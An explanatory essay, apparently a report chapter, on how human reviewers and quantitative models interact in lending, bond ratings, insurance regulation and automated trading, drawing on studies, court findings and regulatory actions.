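A model can also lack information because the world has changed since its developers trained it. *When Models Fail* (2025) examines American car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. At the lenders it covers, a computer, roughly speaking, approves the strongest applications, rejects the weakest and refers the rest to a credit analyst. The study finds that the share of automated decisions jumps at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are similar, but more of those above it have their loans approved by the computer rather than an analyst.

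Before the pandemic, the automated loans performed better than the human underwriters' loans, as they had in the car lender's experiment. Among loans made in the first three quarters after the pandemic began, the underwriters' loans performed better. The change was concentrated in the poorest tenth of borrowers, many of whom had lost work or pay.

The study's explanation is that the models relied on old data while people could react to the news. That is plausible but inferred from how the loans turned out. The study found no significant change in borrowers' recorded characteristics, loan terms or how many loans went through each route, so if the underwriters adapted, they must have used something the data do not record. The three quarters are also too short to show whether the underwriters' advantage would have lasted once lenders retrained their models. Still, a lender that compared people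 with a model only in stable years could easily underestimate the people.

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Since then, officers have made the decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more profit over what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they used more soft information (facts that are hard to verify or put into numbers). They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. These are patterns in the company's loan records, so other differences between the loans may explain part of them.

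A lender's instructions to its officers about how to use the advice may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

### Overruling a model without improving on it

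Willingness to disagree with a model is not enough, though. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

Each banker chose between borrowers in 12 pairs. The borrowers were members of the public who had earlier received 100 units of experimental money, seen it grow to 300, and decided how much to send back. The banker saw each borrower's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The human resources staff made similar choices between job applicants, who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task.

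Some of the professionals worked alone. Others had advice from either a model that used gender and nationality or a "fair" model that left those attributes out, and the researchers told them which model it was.

The professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, and on average they earned no more than people who had no model. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one.

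The discriminatory advice still affected their choices. The professionals had favoured women when they worked without a model, but they discriminated against women when given a model that favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality. The professionals were losing money and passing on the model's bias even though they rejected nearly half of its clear recommendations. An inspector who saw only the rejections might think they were supervising it closely.

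The experiment gave the professionals very little chance to do better. They knew only six facts about each applicant, all of which the model's developers also had, and they could not telephone anyone or visit a business. Only a few euros were at stake. The experiment is good evidence that people can add noise and prejudice when they have no extra information, but weaker evidence about a bank where officers know their customers.

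### Knowledge, pay and feedback

Lenders usually say they keep loan officers because the officers know things the score leaves out. The results from the suppliers and the Zhejiang lender support this. But officers also need a reason to use that knowledge for the lender. Officers at the European bank may well have known useful things about their customers, but their pay encouraged them to work on getting applications past the cut-off. The suppliers stood to lose their own money if a customer didn't pay, although the prospect of a sale could still tempt them into a bad risk. At BancaMia, committee members shared in the results of the loans, and a score that contained no new facts was enough to get them to make more decisions.

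The evidence for giving officers feedback is weaker, because none of these experiments varied whether officers learned how their decisions turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their experiment afterwards. The interviewees complained that without feedback they could not judge the AI's performance or their own, and they wanted better guidance on when to override the AI.

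Feedback in lending is slow even when a firm collects it. At the car lender, default rates on the underwriters' loans and the machine's just below the 125% line differed by less than half a percentage point after a year, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap took three years to reach 8 points, and by then an underwriter could have repeated the same mistake on many more loans.

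## Who decided a structured bond's rating, the committee or the model?

Bond rating agencies also used models to predict default, but their staff had more freedom than most loan officers to depart from the model's result. A committee voted on each rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies often gave top ratings to more debt than their own models supported.

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. The top grade is AAA (Moody's writes it Aaa), followed by AA, A and BBB, and anything under BBB is below investment grade. The three largest agencies are Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, and the seller of a bond usually pays for its rating. An analyst studies the bond and recommends a rating, then a committee of colleagues, which holds the formal authority, discusses it and votes. Griffin and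 Tang (2009) point out in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that Fitch and Moody's both stated in published documents that a committee determined the rating and that the model's output did not settle it.

### How a simulation sets the size of the AAA tranche

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is usually a company that a bank sets up to hold a pool of loans or bonds. The company pays for the pool by selling its own bonds in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and reach the top tranche only after wiping out every tranche beneath it. Because of this order, a pool of mediocre loans can support a large AAA tranche. Between 1997 and 2007, AAA bonds made up 84.1% of the rated CDO debt in Griffin and Tang's data, compared with 11.6% of rated corporate bonds.

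The agency has to work out how large the AAA tranche can be. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of equal size, each with a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays back nothing. Suppose the agency rates a tranche AAA only if it loses money in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated futures. If the loans default independently, about ten will default in a typical future, and more than 20 will default in fewer than one future in 1,000. The lower tranches therefore need to absorb 20 defaults, and the AAA tranche can make up the other 80% of the CDO.

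Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a recession. Each loan has a 30% chance of default in a recession and a 5% chance otherwise, so its overall chance is still 10%. But defaults are now correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. To meet the same standard, the lower tranches have to absorb 42 defaults, and the AAA tranche shrinks to 58%. The whole difference comes from the assumption about correlation.

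S&P and Fitch ran simulations of this kind, using estimates of each asset's default risk, the correlations between assets and the money recovered after a default. Moody's long used a shortcut that treated the pool as a smaller number of independent loans. The agencies also required the bank arranging the CDO to run a cash-flow test, which checked that each tranche could survive enough losses under different interest rates and patterns of default.

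Griffin and Tang built their own simple simulation and tried it on a real CDO that held 210 loans to 91 borrowers. The loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade. Assuming that 40% of the money was recovered after each default, the simulation still gave an AAA tranche of 53.5%.

The arranging banks could use the agencies' software for free, so a bank could try out different pools and tranche sizes and see the likely rating before it asked for one. If the agency disagreed, the bank could redesign the deal, argue about the assumptions, or pay a small fee to end the contract and go to another agency.

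### How S&P rated the Rembrandt notes

An Australian lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how one of these ratings came about. Local councils sued after losing more than 90% of the money they had put into an AAA-rated constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product the bank ABN Amro had invented in about April 2006. The trial judge, Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, agreed with evidence that described it as "grotesquely complicated".

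Investors in a CPDO were in effect selling insurance against defaults by the companies in two market indices. The yearly price of that insurance, as a percentage of the sum insured, is called the spread. If spreads rose after the CPDO had sold its insurance, it had sold too cheaply and showed a loss. The CPDO could insure up to 15 times the money that investors had put in, and its rules required it to take more risk after a loss, up to that limit. ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler doubling his bets. Within ten years the CPDO would either earn enough to stop taking risk or lose about 90% of the investors' money.

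ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would model the CPDO. S&P would simulate its performance, generally 100,000 times. To earn a AAA rating, the CPDO had to fail in less than 0.728% of the runs (fewer than 728 in 100,000).

The result depended heavily on a few assumptions about spreads. One was volatility, or how far spreads could move at any moment, and higher volatility made failure more likely. Another was the long-term average to which spreads tended to return. A higher average made failure less likely, even though spreads rise when investors see more risk. The model generated defaults separately from spreads, so a simulated CPDO could collect higher premiums without suffering more defaults, which Jagot thought might explain this result. At least one person at S&P thought ABN Amro had "gamed" the model, intentionally or not.

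S&P began with a volatility of 35%, the figure it had used for another product based on the same indices, and a long-term average spread of 0.72%. With either figure and the rest of ABN Amro's assumptions, the CPDO would not have been rated AAA. ABN Amro wanted 25% and 1.00%. It told S&P in writing five times that the historical volatility was 15%, when it was about 28%. S&P believed the bank and did not calculate the volatility itself, although Jagot found that it could easily have done so.

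| Assumption | S&P at first | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's final version | Historical figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 35% | 25% | 15% | about 28% |
| Long-term average spread | 0.72% | 1.00% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% for nine | about 0.5% |

The report to S&P's committee recommended ABN Amro's figures. The committee objected to the 1.00% spread because it was about double the historical average, and spreads at the time were around 0.40% or less. It decided that the model had to allow for spreads staying low. The objection was sound and on its own would have made AAA harder to get. But the committee also wanted to pair the low spreads with what it believed was the real volatility, so S&P used 15%, which was even lower than the bank had proposed and made AAA much easier to get.

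S&P then had to choose how long to assume the low spreads would last. The CPDO earned AAA with one year at 0.40% and nine at 0.80%. S&P knew the CPDO would have failed with two years at 0.40%. Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year over two, except that one year produced the AAA.

This committee challenged an important assumption in the analysts' recommendation and had it changed. Someone who read the minutes would probably have found them reassuring, but the objection made no difference to the rating, because both the original figures and their replacements led to AAA.

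The model didn't decide the rating either. With S&P's original assumptions, the same model would have produced a lower one. ABN Amro wanted AAA from the start, and S&P changed its assumptions until the model produced that rating. The loan officers at the European bank did something similar when they re-entered a customer's debts until the application passed. But they changed facts about a customer without the bank's knowledge, while S&P's changes to its assumptions went through its own committee.

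In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a principal who knows less than her agent can still protect herself if she can demand evidence. S&P could have done so here by having someone calculate the volatility.

ABN Amro then created versions of the CPDO for Australian investors, called the Rembrandt notes, which S&P checked much less carefully. On 5 September 2006 S&P rated one version using month-old simulations that started from a spread of 0.36%. The actual spread had fallen to about 0.32%, low enough for the notes to fail the AAA test even with S&P's other generous assumptions. On 31 October it rated the next version, Rembrandt 2006-3, without running the model, because it treated the notes as a copy. By then S&P had recognised that it should assume a volatility of 25%, which would have made these notes fail too.

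S&P's staff were already worried. One wrote of "a crisis in CPDO land". The senior analyst involved in the rating said he or she knew how the CPDO ratings came about and that "they had nothing to do with the model". A colleague in New York thought ABN Amro had "simply bulldozed" the rating through.

Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the 2006-3 notes from Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that had long served local councils. The councils relied on the AAA rating and could not have checked it themselves. The notes collapsed in October 2008, after spreads had risen and stayed high. At trial in 2012, Jagot found that S&P's rating was negligent and misleading and that no reasonably competent agency could have given it. She held S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses.

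The defendants appealed and lost in June 2014. By then S&P accepted that the AAA rating was flawed, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). SBS's *Councils win GFC compensation appeal* reported that the appeal judges also made each defendant liable for the whole loss instead of a third. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) notes that Jagot's ruling is believed to be the first against a rating agency for both negligence and misleading conduct.

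Some commentators thought S&P was taking too much of the blame. GlobalCapital's *Using S&P as a punchbag distracts from bigger questions* argued that ABN Amro's role should be a focus. Jagot's findings partly support this, since she concluded that S&P could not rationally have rated the first CPDO AAA without the bank's false volatility figure. ABN Amro also decided not to tell S&P that investors were asking about a cost missing from the model, for fear of opening "a can of worms". But S&P had recognised the volatility problem before it rated the 2006-3 notes, so it can't blame the bank's figure for that rating.

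### How far ratings departed from the model

A single lawsuit can't show how agencies normally worked, and CPDOs were unusual products. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, none of them CPDOs, using data from one of the three large agencies. For each CDO, they compared the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's default model would have allowed with the size of its actual AAA tranche. The difference is an out-of-model adjustment, a change that rating staff make to the model's result.

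On average, the AAA tranche was 12.1 percentage points larger than under the model alone, at roughly 75% of the CDO instead of 63%, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. These figures come from the 2009 draft. Griffin and Tang (2012) published the study in the *Journal of Finance*, where the abstract also reports frequent upward adjustments for the same 916 CDOs.

The adjustments made very different CDOs look alike. In the fifth of the sample where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, it allowed 42.6% of the pool on average, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest, the average AAA tranche was 85.3% and the adjustment was essentially zero. The pools that were riskiest according to the model therefore got the most extra AAA. In that group, the AAA tranche allowed by the model would have been safe until the pool had lost 57.4% of its value, while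 the actual tranche was safe only up to a 30.6% loss.

The agencies said they also considered things outside the default model, such as the quality of the pool's manager, insurance and the legal documents. But Griffin and Tang found that managers' experience, insurance and other financial protections did not explain the adjustments. If rating staff had known something that the data left out, as the suppliers using Credit2B did about their more obscure customers, the CDOs with larger adjustments should have held up about as well as the rest. Instead, they later suffered worse downgrades.

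The agency also applied its own standards leniently. Each rating has a maximum probability of default, much like a lender's cut-off score. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. Combining this with the adjustments, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In their 2009 draft, they put the difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

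People at this agency clearly still controlled the ratings, since they often overrode the model. Investors in the AAA tranches would have been safer if the agency had followed the model, because those tranches would have been smaller, with more of the pool beneath them to absorb losses. Griffin and Tang could not tell exactly how the final ratings came to differ from the model's, so the data do not show whether analysts, managers or committees were most responsible.

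The model had weaknesses too. It depended on guesses about correlation, and an analyst at one agency complained that it missed half of a deal's risk, adding that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in the sample were intact. Some of the others would probably have failed even if the AAA portion of the deal had been kept to the size the model allowed.

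### Why the adjustments went up

Competition between the agencies explains part of this. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) examined 724 CDOs with data from both S&P and Moody's. For the same pools, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3% on average and their correlations by 57.6%, enough to change the size of the AAA tranche by 8.9%. Yet the AAA tranches they approved were typically identical in size.

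Most CDOs rated by either Moody's or S&P were rated by both, so banks were not simply discarding the stricter rating. Doing so would have inflated ratings even if every agency was honest. Griffin and colleagues found instead that the stricter agency moved towards its rival. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its own result upward by about 4%.

The assumptions that the agencies set aside also helped predict downgrades. The agency that had considered a CDO riskier, whether S&P or Moody's, later tended to downgrade it further.

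Aghion and Tirole's theory left open whether a second superior makes scrutiny stronger or weaker. In this market, a second rating agency seems to have weakened it, because each agency could lose business to the other by being strict. Investors didn't know this. A later version of *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that investors paid extra for CDOs with two ratings, even though AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by one.

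### Poor records and the agencies' defence

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined S&P, Moody's and Fitch for ten months and found that they had not always documented why they departed from their models or why their committees decided as they did (SEC, 2008). None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage bonds and CDOs. Deals had become more numerous and more complex since 2002, and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that when the firms were short of staff "they often cut corners".

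By then the OCC had been telling American banks for a decade to record the reason for every scorecard override, even on a small loan, and to track how the loan turned out. Some of these rating agencies kept worse records than that when they enlarged an AAA tranche by tens of millions of dollars.

The agencies denied acting improperly. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and that the SEC had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct as far as it went, since examiners had gone through more than two million emails and found mainly a few embarrassing ones. But when an agency has not recorded why it made an adjustment, an examiner can hardly tell whether the change was a considered judgement or a favour to a client.

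Sharma also said that virtually nobody had anticipated the collapse. This is a reasonable defence of AAA ratings that failed because the whole market fell. It explains less convincingly why the CDOs with the largest adjustments did worse than the others. Still, those CDOs tended to hold the pools the model had treated as riskiest, and an unexpected crash may have hurt such pools the most.

### The coding error at Moody's

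Moody's also rated CPDOs, using a model it built in the summer of 2006. It gave its first CPDO an Aaa rating that September and had rated the notes of eleven more issuers by the end of the year. According to an SEC investigation (2010), a coding error had raised the model's results for eleven of the twelve by 1.5 to 3.5 notches. A notch is one step on the rating scale, and three notches below Aaa is Aa3. The affected notes had a face value of just under $1 billion.

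In January 2007, Moody's model and an investment bank's model gave different results for a new deal. An analyst in New York traced the difference to a bug that Moody's had missed for months. Banks' ability to model ratings themselves had helped them design deals to get AAA, but in this case it helped expose Moody's mistake.

Until January, the people approving the ratings had relied on a result they did not know was wrong. Once they learned of the error, the decision was theirs. One committee member suggested in an email that they accept milder assumptions to limit the effect on the ratings, rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug".

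Moody's fixed the code in February but did not change the ratings. In April the committee of senior staff, meeting in France and Britain, voted not to downgrade the notes. Since the notes were performing well, its members thought they could not justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also considered the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, the damage to Moody's reputation, and their wish not to confirm a competitor's criticisms. Moody's own rules forbade committees to consider such things.

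The committee finally began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market conditions. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May. Moody's investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not pursue a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over decisions made in Europe.

The committee had senior members, a repaired model and the authority to correct the ratings, so a stronger human check would not obviously have helped at this point. The committee lacked a good enough reason to admit the mistake, and nobody outside Moody's knew enough to demand that it do so.

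### Enforcement since 2020

American regulators have since brought several cases over adjustments to ratings of commercial mortgage-backed securities, bonds backed by loans on property such as offices and hotels. The published charges concern how agencies controlled and disclosed their analysts' judgement, and do not amount to a ban on departing from a model.

In September 2020 the SEC (2020) announced that Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) would pay more than $2 million to settle charges over these bonds and another product. KBRA had let analysts make adjustments that materially changed final ratings, without requiring any method for deciding when or how to make them. Orrick's *SEC settles with ratings agency for $2 million over inadequate policies* (2020) explains that KBRA told analysts to "use their professional judgment" and did not require them to record their reasons.

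The SEC (2021) then sued Morningstar Credit Ratings over undisclosed adjustments. According to the SEC's *Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC*, analysts had changed key stresses in the model, its assumptions about how badly things might go, in 30 deals from 2015 and 2016. In a statement reported by Daily Maverick, Morningstar called these alleged "technical violations" and said it had complied with the rules. It later agreed to a penalty of $1.15 million.

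In September 2023 another agency, DBRS, agreed to pay $8 million to settle two sets of charges. The SEC (2023) accused it of failing to preserve electronic records, including messages on employees' personal devices, and of breaking the rules on disclosure and internal controls when it rated commercial mortgage bonds.

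## Why did investors and regulators follow ratings they were free to question?

Insurers, banks and large funds were better able to question a rating than the Australian councils, because they employed credit analysts and no rating agency could make them buy a bond. But regulators and clients had written ratings into the rules these investors worked under, so a rating had consequences even for an investor who disagreed with it.

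State regulators oversee American insurers and work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC grades the bonds that insurers own, from 1.A for the safest down to 6. According to American Banker's *Treasury meets with life insurers to discuss private credit*, the grade determines insurers' investment limits and how much capital they need to absorb losses.

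If a bond has an eligible agency rating, the NAIC automatically translates that rating into its own grade. AAA becomes 1.A, for example, and BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, becomes 2.C. The NAIC calls this filing exemption because the insurer doesn't have to submit the bond to analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office.

### How a rating came to settle the matter

Regulators had practical reasons to use ratings. They needed a common measure of risk for a huge number of bonds, and insurers have an interest in calling the bonds they hold safe. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), who all work for the NAIC, add in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* that using the agencies' expertise frees regulators from full-scale credit modelling.

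A pension fund that hires an outside manager has a similar problem. It might allow her to hold only bonds rated BBB− or better, because that rule is easy to check. If an agency cuts a bond to BB+, she has to sell it, even if the price has already fallen and she thinks the agency is wrong.

Once a rule like this exists, an investor's own analysis is worth less. Suppose an insurer can buy either of two $100 million bonds, both rated A, one paying 5% interest and the other 6%. The capital charge is the same for both, but the insurer's analyst thinks the 6% bond is much riskier than its rating implies. If the insurer takes her advice and buys the 5% bond, it gives up $1 million a year, and she will seem to have been wrong if the other bond never defaults. If the insurer ignores her and the 6% bond defaults, everyone involved can point out that it was rated A. British branch managers were in much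 the same position when they considered overriding a credit score.

If the analyst thinks a BBB bond deserves an A, disagreeing with the rating doesn't help either, because the insurer must still hold the capital required for a BBB.

As Aghion and Tirole's theory would predict, an insurer has less reason to employ analysts when their findings don't affect its capital charges, and if it employs fewer, it has fewer people who could spot a bad rating. It still has some incentive to do research, because it loses money when its bonds default.

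### What one step on the scale can cost

The NAIC's new charges for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs that hold company loans, show how much can depend on a grade. From the end of 2026, the charge is 0.04% for a tranche graded 1.A and 92.56% for one graded 6 (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026, *NAIC Report*). On a $10 million holding, that is $4,000 or $9.256 million. The charge is not the insurer's final capital requirement, because it goes into a larger formula with the insurer's other risks.

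A single step in grade can also matter a great deal. The rule defines a tranche as thin if it makes up 4% of the CLO or less. Once losses reach a thin tranche, small further losses can wipe it out. If the CLO holds widely traded loans and the thin tranche has a grade of 2.C or below, the insurer pays a surcharge of 11.77%.

Suppose an insurer owns $10 million of a thin tranche rated BBB, which is a 2.B, and the agency lowers the rating one notch to BBB−. The surcharge then applies and adds $1.177 million to the insurer's capital charge, on top of any change in the basic rate. As KBRA points out about charges of this kind, a higher capital requirement is not a loss. The tranche may still repay in full. But the insurer has to find the capital or sell, whatever it thinks of the tranche.

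Regulators have good reason to have someone outside the insurer grade its investments. NAIC staff reviewed insurers' 2025 financial statements and looked at one group of holdings for which insurers had reported a grade from the Securities Valuation Office to get a lower charge. Baysinger and colleagues report that 57% of these holdings either had no such grade or had a worse one than the insurer reported. Some of the errors may have been honest mistakes.

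### Attempts to bring back judgement

In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published principles against mechanistic reliance on credit ratings. It wanted authorities to remove ratings from their rules where they could, and banks and investors to assess credit risk themselves. The same year, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose Section 939A required federal agencies to replace their requirements to rely on credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness.

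Sonnichsen and colleagues note that state insurance regulators "can and do" rely on ratings, while the law now forbids some other financial regulators to do so. Section 939A applies to federal agencies, and the states regulate insurance.

European and British bank supervisors still use ratings to set banks' capital, but they check how they convert each agency's ratings into steps on their own scale. The rating agency Fitch described their method to the NAIC in August 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026). The supervisors compare how often each agency's rated borrowers defaulted over three years with a benchmark for each step. They then consider other factors, discuss the result with the agency and consult the public. They judge the agency's record as a whole, and nobody has to reconsider a particular bond.

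Taking ratings out of a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will use judgement instead. American life insurers' residential mortgage loans carry a charge of 0.68%, whatever the quality of the loan. Baysinger and colleagues report that life insurers' holdings of these loans have grown by an average of 37.1% a year since 2021, and that regulators suspect some of the loans are closer to commercial property lending, which can carry a higher charge. The low charge may not have caused the growth. Still, this kind of rule makes insurers depend on a label, just as other rules make them depend on a rating, and the label contains less information.

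### The NAIC's dependence on the agencies

The NAIC now wants to move away from what its staff call "blind reliance" on ratings. Eight agencies supply it with ratings, and to qualify, an agency has needed only to register with the SEC and apply. Sonnichsen and colleagues acknowledge that this left insurance regulators relying on the agencies "with no oversight".

A computer breach in 2026 showed how much the NAIC depended on the agencies' ratings. In mid-June an intruder got into the NAIC's systems and reached some of the agencies' data. Some agencies stopped sending their ratings, and from June 18 the NAIC suspended all grades based on agency ratings. The data feeds were back by August 6, but by then the NAIC's analysts had a large backlog that they did not expect to clear until the end of the year. The NAIC had no quick way to replace the missing ratings with its own judgements, and it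 responded by giving insurers more time to file paperwork on their privately rated bonds.

The NAIC had already tried to do without ratings for one kind of investment. In 2023 it decided that its own staff would model every CLO that insurers held and grade the tranches from the results. It was worried that an insurer could hold less capital by buying every tranche of a CLO than by buying the loans directly, even though the risk is the same. The plan was due to start at the end of 2024, but the NAIC postponed it several times.

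Meanwhile the American Academy of Actuaries studied the question by modelling the CLOs that hold widely traded loans. It found that ratings helped predict the risk, and it recommended that the NAIC keep using them and change the capital charges instead. The NAIC agreed, and the charges in the example above are the result. In August 2026 its staff proposed to formally drop the plan to model every CLO.

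The NAIC used evidence to decide how far to trust the ratings, then set the charges to match. This suggests that people who rely on ratings are not always afraid to question them. The decision's weakness is that the NAIC applied the new charges to all CLOs and other CDOs for 2026, including kinds the Academy had not modelled. The NAIC plans to keep studying those.

### How a challenge to a rating works

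The NAIC's other reform lets its analysts challenge the rating of a particular bond. Ivey (2024), in *NAIC Proposal on Credit Rating Alteration Stalls*, reported that an NAIC task force had recommended it but that the NAIC did not move ahead with it at its August meeting. Mondaq's *NAIC committee adopts new procedures allowing discretion on rated securities* then reported that a senior committee approved it on August 29, despite controversy in the industry. The NAIC adopted it on November 19, 2024.

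Sonnichsen and colleagues set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A state regulator or a member of the valuation office's staff notices a bond whose rating seems unreasonable.
2. The office's credit committee discusses it. If the committee disagrees, the matter ends there. If it agrees, the office marks the bond as under review and asks every insurer that owns it for information.
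3. The insurers have 45 days to reply and can get 45 more. If nobody replies within 90 days, the office can move towards removing the rating.
4. The office analyses the bond, discusses it with the insurers and gives them a written summary. The insurers can bring in the rating agency.
5. The credit committee decides on its own grade. It can go further only if this differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
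6. A group of state regulators hears both sides, deliberates in private and votes.

If the regulators vote to remove the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating. If the bond has no other rating, the valuation office's grade applies. The insurer can ask for the old rating back in a later year.

The analysts can put a bond under review and argue against the agency's rating, but the regulators make the final decision. A rating takes effect automatically if nobody challenges it, whereas rejecting one requires several groups of people.

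The three-notch test also lets some important rating mistakes stand. In the earlier example, a thin tranche rated BBB escaped a surcharge of $1.177 million. If the valuation office thought it should be BBB−, which would trigger the surcharge, the BBB would still stand because the difference is only one notch. It would stand even if the office thought the tranche belonged below investment grade, at BB+, two notches away. Analysts often differ by a notch, and the test protects insurers from disputes over such small differences, but it would never catch an agency that was always two notches too generous.

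### Whether regulators have used it

The power formally took effect on January 1, 2026, but the NAIC had not finished the technology it needed. In June KBRA still described the start as delayed. By the August meeting the basic functions were working, and the chair of the responsible group announced that the process was operational. The minutes of that meeting don't mention any bond that had gone through it. The NAIC has promised to publish an anonymous summary within 45 days of removing a rating and to report on each year's cases the following spring, so the first annual report should appear in spring 2027.

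Even then, there may not be many cases. Sonnichsen and colleagues say regulators expect "very limited use" of the power and intend it for "the most egregious circumstances". The power could still be useful, because agencies that expect a challenge may rate more carefully, just as the lending director's staff stopped proposing casino loans. Testing this would require comparing the ratings that agencies gave before and after the power took effect, especially on bonds that several agencies had rated.

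Rating agencies will have less to fear from a challenge if the people who vote on it have reasons to be lenient. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the chief executive of Apollo, an investment firm with a large life insurance business, warned that states could be tempted to loosen their rules to attract insurers. The insurer's home regulator is invited to take part in the challenge procedure, but regulators from other states also take part.

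The NAIC has already found another use for its power to challenge ratings, which is to reassure outsiders. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether regulators were keeping up with insurers' growing investments in private credit, which broadly means loans and bonds that don't trade on public markets. Beinsure's *NAIC tightens oversight of private credit and insurer investments* (2026) reports the NAIC's estimate that about 13% of insurers' investments are private credit in this broad sense, and that the newer kinds it is watching most closely make up less than 6%. In its reply to Warren on September 24, the NAIC listed the ability to challenge ratings among its improvements. Meyer and Rowan would have recognised this use of a new procedure. The NAIC also cited other measures, and its staff say its cash-flow and stress tests apply "regardless of credit ratings".

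### What insurers and rating agencies object to

Much of the argument is about private letter ratings, which an agency gives only to the parties involved. NAIC staff say these can make an investment's risk harder to assess. KBRA replies that it uses the same methods and committees for private and public ratings, and that its studies show both performing consistently. It expects challenges to affect particular bonds, not insurers in general. KBRA earns money from these ratings, so its defence needs checking, but its prediction is plausible given the three-notch test and the NAIC's own plans.

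The sharper objections are to a second reform, which would examine whole agencies instead of single bonds. In May 2026 the NAIC proposed to look for signs of trouble in an agency's ratings, test the ratings in detail where the risk seemed high, and stop accepting the agency if the trouble persisted. Agencies it already accepts would get provisional approval for 36 months.

Insurers' associations supported the aim but worried that if the NAIC acted against an agency, the capital charges on many bonds could change at once, through no fault of the insurers that owned them. The Private Placement Investors Association asked for a chance to comment before any vote and a written explanation afterwards. Others argued that only the SEC may regulate rating agencies. Jake Garn, the Utah regulator who chairs the group, answered that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to do their jobs and was only trying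 to become a better-informed user of ratings.

KBRA and Fitch both objected to judging an agency by how closely it agrees with others. KBRA argued that markets need different opinions, which is reasonable given the matching AAA ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to tranches before 2008. A regulator who punished disagreement could encourage more matching ratings.

Fitch wanted the NAIC to compare each agency's ratings with that agency's record of defaults, as European supervisors do. This works well for ordinary company bonds, which have a long history, but badly for new kinds of investment that have had no time to default. In 2006 S&P had no record of CPDO defaults, and a supervisor who relied on S&P's overall record would have had no reason to question the AAA rating. Someone has to examine the assumptions behind ratings of such investments before losses occur. The NAIC has sent its proposal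 back to its staff and the accounting firm PwC for revision.

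## What were people still deciding on automated trading desks?

On an automated trading desk, people still approve things such as a new model, a list of several hundred shares to sell, or a yearly statement that the firm's controls work. They don't approve orders one at a time, because software sends them faster than anyone can read them. Insurance regulators, by contrast, can spend months deciding whether to reject a bond's rating.

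### Who does what on an automated desk

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell a million shares. If the broker offered them all at once, the price would drop. So software splits this parent order into many small child orders and chooses when and where to send each one. A common method spreads the child orders over the day so that the fund gets roughly the market's average price. People still decide which shares to trade, how many, and which method the software uses.

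Quantitative funds also automate an earlier step. Their models forecast prices, and the forecasts determine what the fund buys and sells. The staff build the models, set their parameters (the numbers that control how a model behaves) and decide how much money to trade with them.

People also set the limits on what the software may do. A trader can dismiss a soft block, which is only a warning, but not a hard block, which stops the order. According to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, regulators require investment firms to comply with order limits, keep testing and monitoring their algorithms, have a way to halt trading immediately, and report regularly on their risk controls.

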